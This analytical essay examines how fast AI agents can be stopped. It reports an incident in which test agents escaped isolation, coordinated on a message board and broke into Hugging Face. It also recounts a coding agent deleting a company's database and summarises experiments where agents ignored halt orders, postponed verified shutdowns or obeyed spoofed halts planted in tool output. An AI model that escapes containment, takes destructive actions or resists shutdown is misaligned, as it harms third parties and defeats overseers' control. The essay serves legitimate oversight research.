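The owner in that example could stop her agent in two seconds, but the best-documented real stops have been much slower. Summer Yue needed more than three minutes to stop the agent that deleted her email. In July 2026, OpenAI needed more than a week to stop agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

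### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Many of the agents shared notes on an improvised message board, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

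The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Received an alert, investigated and let the test run on |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared software repository | Received an alert, took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
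| 7 July | | Resumed its security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | | Blocked new runs and linked its agents to the break-in |
| 29 July | | Shut down one last version of the model |

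After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. ExploitGym is meant to draw out hacking skills, so signs of hacking may have looked normal to the staff.

A week later the agents used the repository so heavily that it went down. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, and the responders took it offline the same day. A rebuilt version went online early on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

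The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of the company's servers. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

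The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials because the attacker had used them. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

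### Where the time went

OpenAI received an alert nearly eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face server. Its responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, so about 97% of the delay came before the alert. Even an instant decision on 19 July would have come six days after the intrusion ended. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

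The five and a half hours still had consequences for OpenAI itself. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store, took full control of a server and created an administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved the challenge it had been set, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

Halting the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file collections that served as the message board. One of the accounts had existed for about eight hours, including more than seven after responders began stopping the runs.

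Shutting down the models took even longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. It then found another version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI does not link this version to the attack. The ten days from 19 to 29 July are therefore how long it took to find every copy of a model, and the attackers probably stopped much sooner.

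If the clock instead starts at the alert on 27 June, the delay came from OpenAI's decision to let the run continue. The alert came within about a day of agents first gaining administrator rights in the repository on the evening of 26 June, but OpenAI did not take the repository offline until eight days after the alert.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. For weeks, the people with the power to stop the tests had not received the warning in a form they could act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

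The stop on 5 July was fairly quick, but it lasted only two days. Before resuming the tests, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others. A fast stop prevents little if the same agents soon restart under similar conditions. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI barely address when a system may restart.

### OpenAI's new time limits

OpenAI has since set time limits for parts of this process. It is extending its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. When the monitor detects something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

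The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page quickly. Another planned tool would let responders halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once.

If staff meet both 30-minute limits, the pause comes at most about an hour after the monitor's finding, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. The new default may matter more than the shorter delay. On 27 June, the alert was correct, but the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the test.

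An hour is still a long time at the speed the agents work. On 11 July, they first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38. By 05:04 they had posted working credentials on their message board, where any other agent could pick them up. A notice that took the full 30 minutes would not have arrived until 05:08.

The limits therefore help only if the monitor detects trouble well before the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, and on 9 July one of them took control of the virtual machine that contained its test environment. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own, and because the company has studied this attack closely, its monitor may detect it more easily than a new one.

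False alarms will also matter a lot. Staff who must pause an experiment whenever they cannot clear an alert within half an hour may start clearing alerts too readily, especially if most turn out to be harmless.

### Minutes for a mailbox, seconds for a database

Yue detected the problem much faster than OpenAI did. After she first suspected something was wrong, she took about a minute to decide to stop the agent. The rest of the delay came from not being able to stop it from her phone. A button on her phone that killed the processes on her computer would have saved about two minutes, plus the time she spent running to the computer.

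Yue also had little reason to expect trouble. The agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she pointed it at this inbox, according to Tom's Hardware. She later called it a "rookie mistake" to rely on her trial with a small inbox, Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses, had far less time in April 2026. It was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent used a token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised allowed deletions.

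The volume held the company's live data and its recent backups. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent deleted all of this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* partly blames Railway, whose system wiped the backups along with the main database.

Even someone watching the screen would have struggled to read the command, understand it and kill the process in nine seconds. The deadline may have been even earlier, when Railway accepted the request. Stopping the agent late at PocketOS would not have saved anything, whereas Yue could still save the mail her agent had not reached.

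Recovering the data afterwards limited the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry written by an AI system, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The Verge reports that the company eventually got its data back, but advises caution about some details because they come from the chatbot's own explanation. Crane is the source for the claims that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request.

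### How often users interrupt coding agents

Accidents that reach the news are a poor guide to ordinary use, in which people often stop agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It divided that use into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. People who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

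As users gained experience, they also let the agent act without asking for approval more often, from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from outside Anthropic, shows a similar rate. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed about the same over time. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that individuals interrupt more as they gain experience, since a steady flow of new users would keep the average down.

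Most turns leave little time to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in SWE-chat. One turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes at the peak in Anthropic's data and 55 minutes in SWE-chat. Few people are likely to watch a screen for that long, so users may be less likely to notice a problem during a long turn, even though they have more time to step in.

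Baumann and colleagues found that users complained about or corrected the agent's work after it finished in response to about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times the rate at which they interrupted it. Objecting afterward is good enough for most programming work, because the user can restore the earlier version of a file. It is too late when the action cannot be undone.

The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many accidents people prevented. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other people interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The figures do not measure how long people took to interrupt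 after the first sign of a problem.

Actions that would require a fast stop seem to be rare so far. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built, and judged 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, irreversible. Its model made these judgements from single tool calls and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Waghmare and Sufi rated more than half of the tools that change something as irreversible, but agents evidently don't use those tools often.

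Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a programmer objected to what an agent had done, and found 16,118. In about 90% the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and in 8% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the programmer had not yet saved to it.

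The agents seldom caught these problems themselves. Only 1,504 of the cases have a resolution in the log. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Tang and colleagues warn that the low rate of lasting damage doesn't mean the agents are safe, since it depends on developers reviewing the work as it happens. They doubt that such review can keep up as people give agents longer background jobs.

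The count of 11 is uncertain because a language model rated the damage, and its ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases they checked. The search also misses any damage that the programmer did not mention in the conversation. The result doesn't fully confirm Baumann's, because 5,785 of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

### When the agent waits for an answer

An approval prompt removes the time pressure, but people can still miss a dangerous action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid software developers that Anthropic published in August 2026. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of developers refused it.

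The command would have waited as long as these developers liked, so they did not need faster reactions. They failed to notice the danger, probably because they had become used to approving harmless requests. This failure resembles a trigger failure in the stop-signal task. Paid testers may take less care than people working on their own projects, but the users in Tang's and Baumann's data did not face a planted danger.

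Anthropic used the result to argue for auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. By Anthropic's figures, auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic had collected its figures on interruptions months earlier, so they may no longer reflect how people supervise Claude Code.

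### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. Its entries go back to 2003 and include chatbots, deepfakes and self-driving cars as well as agents. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

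In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez did not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one in which nothing stopped the system.

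Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs that acted in real time. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, and courts intervened in 41. In the remaining 34, a platform or cloud provider cut the system off.

The study records whether and how a system stopped but not how long it took, though some cases indicate the speed. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Government orders can work quickly when one company controls the system. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

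Perez also asked why nothing had stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible in principle but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system, and 126 lacked the technology. The legal and technical counts depend partly on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content, which Perez treated as a legal problem although reliable technical screening does not exist either.

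Perez defines agentic systems as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision. They account for 120 incidents and were stopped in 32% of them, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez leaves open whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous.

In 35 of the incidents with agentic systems, there was no way to stop the system, although one was possible. In 30 of those, the missing element was technical. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and six involved software agents, so the finding applies more to vehicles and robots than to programs that send email or delete files.

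Perez's figures also imply a more common failure, in which a stop is available but nobody uses it. Of the 120 agentic systems, 38 were stopped and 35 had no means of being stopped, which leaves 47 such cases. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff likewise could have ended the test and chose not to.

These numbers are approximate. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance, and personally decided those that involved agentic systems or physical harm. Perez also checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The ratings of how autonomous a system was are among the least reliable. The overall figure of 80% is more reliable, since settling the disputed cases the other way would raise it only to about 86%.

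The larger problem is that the database depends on public reports, and people rarely report a stop that prevents any harm. A programmer who interrupts an agent just before it deletes a folder has no accident to report. The 80% therefore describes failures that became public, and the share of all dangerous actions that people fail to stop could be much lower.

Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. In San Francisco in 2022, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

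## Does a running agent stop when it is told to?

Summer Yue ordered her agent to stop, but it kept issuing commands. Her screenshots don't show whether the model received the order while it was working. In an experiment, a researcher can make sure the order reaches the model and then count the actions the agent takes afterward.

Thamilvendhan Munirathinam tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with an agent that logged in to a server and ran a routine health check, reporting on disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. Its only tool ran read-only commands, and the check typically took four of them.

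After the agent's first or second command, Munirathinam ordered it to issue no further commands, report on the work so far and return control to the operator. In half of the trials, this halt order appeared at the end of the command's output, where a real server could put it. In the other half, it appeared as a message in the conversation. An agent counted as having stopped only if it ran no commands afterwards.

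The test used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Where the halt appeared | Agents that stopped | Agents that mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt. This is the expected number if the halt had no effect, since a four-command check has three commands left after the first and two after the second. When the halt came in the conversation, the agents tended to finish the check and write their summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

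The same models obeyed much more often when told to stay away from a server than when told to stop working on it. In another experiment, Munirathinam showed agents a login notice that prohibited automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15. This may be because an agent at the login has no unfinished work. But the login notice was the first thing the agent saw, whereas the halt instruction came after a page of figures it had asked for, so the experiments differ in more than timing.

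### Asking and enforcing

Models respond differently to the same halt. Munirathinam repeated the health check with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the halt in the output of the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. Gemini mentioned the halt in 19 trials but carried on in three of them. With so few trials, its true rate of stopping could be from 56% to 94%.

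Munirathinam then added a check to the harness so that stopping no longer depended on the model. The check searched every tool result for the line that opens a halt and ended the loop as soon as it found one. Each of six models did a simulated task 20 times with the check and 20 times without it. With the check, the agent stopped in all 120 trials. Without it, the halt was only a request, and the agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%) and took 195 further actions after the halt. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials without the check, while the other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100.

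The perfect score is unsurprising, because a program written to end the loop will end it unless it has a fault. The score does confirm that the check worked with six real models, and the check never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 trials without a halt. However, the check acts between commands, so it can't undo a command that has already taken effect.

Perez calls an instruction "only another consideration the model weighs", however firm the wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises developers to build stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning loop.

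### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so they are old models by December 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven newer models. They cut off a record of an agent at work, inserted a request to shut down and asked a model to continue. They used 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 50 programming sessions from SWE-chat. With six wordings of the request and ten places to insert it, this came to 63,000 tests across the seven models.

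These agents had an advantage over Munirathinam's because their instructions explained in advance how to accept, postpone or refuse a shutdown request, and how to check a digital signature proving that it came from the operator. The models postponed, refused or kept working in 0.8% of the bug-fixing tests, 1.4% of the tests built on SWE-chat sessions and 3.6% of the command-line tests. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

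Those figures slightly overstate the models' compliance because they leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, for example, Fable 5 never defied a request, but it was recorded as stopping in only 94% of tests. Across all seven models, 97% of requests produced a stop on SWE-bench Verified, 90% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 97% on SWE-chat.

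The results were much worse when the request arrived as plain text with no way to check its source. The table compares the two conditions on Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a further test, in which Biyani and colleagues hid a fake emergency halt order in files and query results that the agent read while working. In this test, the agent was supposed to keep working.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake order |
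|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. A halt at the end of a command's output, as in the health check, looks much like planted text, so an agent that can't verify it has some reason to ignore it. The agent has less reason to ignore a halt in the conversation, where instructions normally arrive. Munirathinam's enforced stop has the opposite weakness, since anyone who can get the right line into a tool result can shut the agent down.

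The wording of the request also made a large difference. Without signatures, a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens (the units in which models process text) failed to stop it in 31% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, while an emergency halt attributed to a human overseer failed in only 3%. Both messages ended with an order to terminate immediately, but an agent can take a budget warning as a reason to hurry to finish its task. In one reply, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

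These tests replayed recordings and blocked any further commands, so they don't show whether a live agent would stay stopped. The models may also have recognised the situation as a test and behaved better than usual. When two other models judged the transcripts, they gave the benchmark transcripts an average probability of about 95% or more of being from an evaluation. They were less sure that the programming sessions were evaluations.

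### Not noticing the order

An agent told to stop may carry on because it doesn't notice the order, because it notices but doesn't obey, or because it first finishes a step that was already queued. An unnoticed order has no effect, no matter how early it is sent, while finishing a queued step delays the stop by the time that step takes.

When an agent doesn't notice a halt, the failure resembles a trigger failure in the stop-signal task, in which the person's stopping process never starts. Sending the signal earlier doesn't help in either case. When the halt was in the command's output, the two OpenAI models ignored it after the first command, just as they did after the second.

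The similarity is otherwise limited. Trigger failures are mostly occasional lapses in people who respond to the same signal on other trials. The OpenAI models never mentioned the halt when it appeared in a command's output and always mentioned it when it appeared in the conversation, so the failure depended on where the order was and had little to do with chance. A tone also fades, so a person who misses it can't go back to it. But the halt stayed in the agent's prompt, and the harness sent it to the model again with every later query, giving the model two or three more opportunities to act on it during the same health check.

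It is also hard to tell whether an agent has failed to notice a halt order. Munirathinam judged this by whether the agent mentioned the halt, but a model may process an order, dismiss it and say nothing. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of the replies that didn't comply described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the signature check, which could have shown whether the request was genuine. If these replies had contained only the next command, they would have looked like failures to notice.

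In the tests without signatures, about 12% of requests on the two benchmarks failed. In 77% of those cases the agent continued the task without postponing or refusing, so an overseer who waits for an explicit refusal would miss most of these failures.

### Noticing without obeying

In the clearest cases, an agent checked the order's signature, received confirmation that it was genuine, and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the failures in the SWE-chat sessions, but less than 1% of all the requests there. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

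Munirathinam attributes this behaviour to a drive to complete the task. If that is right, agents should stop more readily when stopping counts as success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested this on multi-stage analysis tasks, some of which an agent should abandon because a prerequisite has failed. The agent has to decide this for itself, without being told to stop. GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 23% of these cases, and in 79% when the instructions added that a justified stop counted as completing the task. But its accuracy in cases where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time under the new instructions, so pressure to finish can't be the whole explanation.

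What an agent writes about stopping is a poor guide to what it does, so an overseer learns more from its tool calls than from its messages. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studied coding agents that were repeatedly asked to improve the same program. On a set of Java homework exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 72% of the turns in which it had said that no further changes were needed. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the SWE-chat sessions, the agent agreed to shut down but chose the command for postponing the shutdown.

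In some experiments, models have evaded shutdown to finish a task. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets most of the results from one test of thirteen models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

### Finishing a queued step first

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes this fault in a set of 67 scenarios about interruption. An agent is running a workflow, such as dispensing medication or moving goods around a warehouse, when someone orders it to stop, pause or wait for a review. Another operation is already queued. A second model then plays a person who urges the agent to continue, for example because the work is almost done or a deadline is close. The tools are simulated, and each run lasts at most four turns.

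The agent fails if it runs the queued operation before pausing, resumes without permission, or acknowledges the pause but keeps calling tools. Jia and colleagues report one rate for these faults combined, so the share of agents that acknowledged a pause and carried on is unknown.

Twelve models ran every scenario under two sets of instructions. The average failure rate was 12.3% in the ratings of one of the four models that judged the runs. Llama-3.3-70B failed in 91% of its runs, and without it the average drops to about 5%. GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never failed. GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped in the health check, failed in only 7.5% of its runs here. The scenarios give the agent tools for pausing and holding work and set clear limits on what it may do during an interruption, which probably helps.

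Repeated pressure may matter more than the queue. Jia and colleagues examined four of the failed runs closely, and in all four the agent behaved safely for the first two turns and failed later. Four runs are too few to generalise from, but they suggest a weakness that a single-reply test can't detect.

Munirathinam's test counts running even one more command after the halt order as a failure, so it can't distinguish finishing a step from ignoring the order. An agent that ran two harmless commands and then reported the halt scored the same as one that disregarded it. Still, the agents in the health check generally completed everything that remained, which is more than a queued step.

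An agent told to halt should sometimes finish a step first. Munirathinam's rules for a halt allow the smallest action needed to leave the system in a safe state, such as cancelling a half-made booking. The harness may also delay the halt if it runs every tool call from one step before it queries the model again.

### When the user changes the request

Users often want an agent to drop part of its plan and continue with the rest. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. In some runs the user corrected a mistake in the request, such as a wrong date or product, and in others the user retracted a condition that was no longer needed. The change usually came at 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken on the original request without interruption.

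Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing 54% of tasks after a revision and 52% after a retraction. Mistral-Large-3 did worst, with 18% and 19%. The revisions are the better test of whether the agent took in the message, because Opus got only 2% of those tasks right without the correction, but got 30% of the retraction tasks right without being told to drop the extra condition. Many of the failures may reflect how hard the tasks are, so these rates don't measure how often agents ignored the user.

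Opus did better with later changes, succeeding in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models did worse with later changes, but their figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four positions. This looks like a copying error, so the finding about smaller models is doubtful.

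One example shows how an agent can accept a message and still act on its old plan. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and had the map recalculate both routes before it answered.

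## Can the chance of stopping in time be calculated?

An agent that can ignore an order to stop may go on working for any length of time. A stop enforced from outside works whatever the model does, so only its timing matters. To calculate the chance that it comes in time, an overseer needs two durations, both counted from the first sign of trouble. *C* is the time until the action commits, and *L* is the stop latency. She prevents the action if *L* is shorter than *C*, so her chance of success is

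P(*L* < *C*)

This is the race model of the stop-signal task with different terms. Applying it to AI agents rather than human responses is an extrapolation, and the worked cases below combine assumptions with figures from other settings.

When *C* is fixed, the chance is the share of stops that take less time than *C*. Suppose that in staged incidents, an operator who notices the problem stops the agent within 20 seconds 80% of the time. If an action commits 20 seconds after the first sign, she has an 80% chance of preventing it. If she also overlooks one incident in ten, as in a trigger failure, the chance drops to 0.9 × 80%, or 72%.

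An agent that does many small things in a row calls for a different sum. At a steady rate *r*, it completes about

*r* × *L*

actions before the stop takes effect. At two emails a second and a latency of 20 seconds, the owner loses 40 emails. The estimate assumes that each action commits separately and that the stop also catches whatever is still in a queue.

### How long an operator needs

Logs of coding agents record when a user interrupted, but not when she could first have seen the problem. Research on automated driving is more useful, because it compares a person's delay with a deadline. When a car driving itself meets a situation it can't handle, the person inside has to take over. Researchers call the time she needs the "take-over time", which corresponds to *L*, and the time available to her the "time budget", which corresponds to *C*.

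*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Drivers holding a phone or another device took about 1.3 seconds longer than those with free hands. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment.

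The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator experiment with 97 people who read, ate, drank, played a game or did nothing while the car drove itself. Average take-over times were about 3 to 5 seconds, but the slowest person, who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. International rules for one self-driving system give the driver 10 seconds before the car stops itself. Some participants took longer than 10 seconds, though nobody had told them about the limit.

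Drivers who responded quickly were not always ready. At one of the two test sites, only 12% of people playing a game on a handheld phone fully stopped and put the phone away when they took over. The Department for Transport also reviews an experiment in which people watched traffic videos and then reconstructed the scene. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to locate the other cars, and at least 20 seconds to judge how fast those cars were going relative to their own.

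An AI agent's overseer will often need longer than these drivers, who were already in their seats, usually had an alarm and knew what to do. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* makes a similar point about ships, where estimates of around 20 seconds or more assume that someone is already in the control room. The agent's operator may be in another room, and she may have to read several commands to tell whether anything is wrong. Khan allows "seconds to minutes" for such a decision. One minute is a reasonable guess for an operator who is nearby but busy.

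### A deletion that commits in a fifth of a second

If the first sign of trouble is a finished command on the screen and the deletion commits 0.2 seconds later, a person has practically no chance of stopping it. A volunteer in a stop-signal experiment, who is waiting for a signal she knows, typically needs 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. Even she would usually be too late, and the computer would still need time to carry out her order. The fastest average time in Zhang's collection is more than three times the deadline.

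Software can be faster. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed two automated checks on 277 steps taken by an agent. LlamaGuard-3-8B took 0.15 seconds per step, which would leave 0.05 seconds to halt the deletion. It outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator who receives its alert has to work out the reason herself, and the time she takes becomes part of *L*. The paper's own checker gives a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the operator, but it took 1.57 seconds per step, far too long to halt a deletion that has already started. Both checks are meant to pause the agent while they run. If they do, the deletion can't start until the check finishes, so neither check has to be faster than the deletion.

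An order takes even longer if a language model has to process it first. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested models as controllers for humanoid robots. Three commercial models typically took about 4 to 6 seconds per operator command, and a small model running on a local computer took 1.26 seconds. The paper concludes that simple, predictable monitors on the robot itself should enforce any time-critical limit.

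The agent in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test took 3.75 seconds per step, so if the problem is visible one step earlier, *C* grows from 0.2 to 3.95 seconds. The slower check then finishes with more than two seconds to spare. A person who reacted as fast as the average driver would also be in time if she recognised the problem immediately.

### A bulk deletion at one email a second

Suppose an agent deletes one email a second, each with its own request, and the operator needs a minute to stop it. The agent can delete about 60 emails in that time. She saves about 240 emails if the inbox held 300, but none if it held 50, because the agent deletes the last one about ten seconds before her stop takes effect.

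An operator as fast as the average driver would lose about three emails, and one as slow as the magazine reader about 24. Neither figure includes the time the system takes to halt. If the agent runs in a container and keeps working through the usual 30-second grace period, the operator who needs a minute loses 90 emails instead of 60. Halving the agent's speed would halve the loss, and so would halving the total time needed to stop it.

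### An intrusion under a one-hour rule

The attack on Hugging Face provides a real example of how fast agents act. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the company's daily counts to 17,613 recorded actions, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600. The company later corrected the length of the attack to about four and a half days, or 6,480 minutes, so the agents averaged about 2.7 actions a minute.

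OpenAI's new time limits allow a latency of about an hour between a monitor's finding and a pause. At their average rate, the agents would complete about 163 actions in that hour, just under 1% of the total.

The busiest day was much worse than the average. The table uses the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and leaves out the first and last days because the campaign covered only part of each.

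| Period | Main activity | Recorded actions | Actions per minute | Actions in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Scouting | 1,135 | 0.8 | 47 |
| 11 July | Spreading through servers and networks | 7,677 | 5.3 | 320 |
| 12 July | Internal network and source code | 3,892 | 2.7 | 162 |
| Whole campaign | | about 17,600 | 2.7 | 163 |

The hour starts when the monitor detects something, which may be long after the first sign. At the average rate, each hour of delay before detection adds 163 actions. The hour is also only a target, and carrying out the pause takes time.

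The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, thinks the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". But one action can matter more than hundreds of others. On 10 July, the full day with the fewest actions, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use.

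If a monitor had immediately reported the first command on a Hugging Face server, a pause an hour later could have prevented the worst of the intrusion. An agent first gained administrator-level access to a group of servers about eight hours after that command, so the pause would have come roughly seven hours before this access.

### What an average hides

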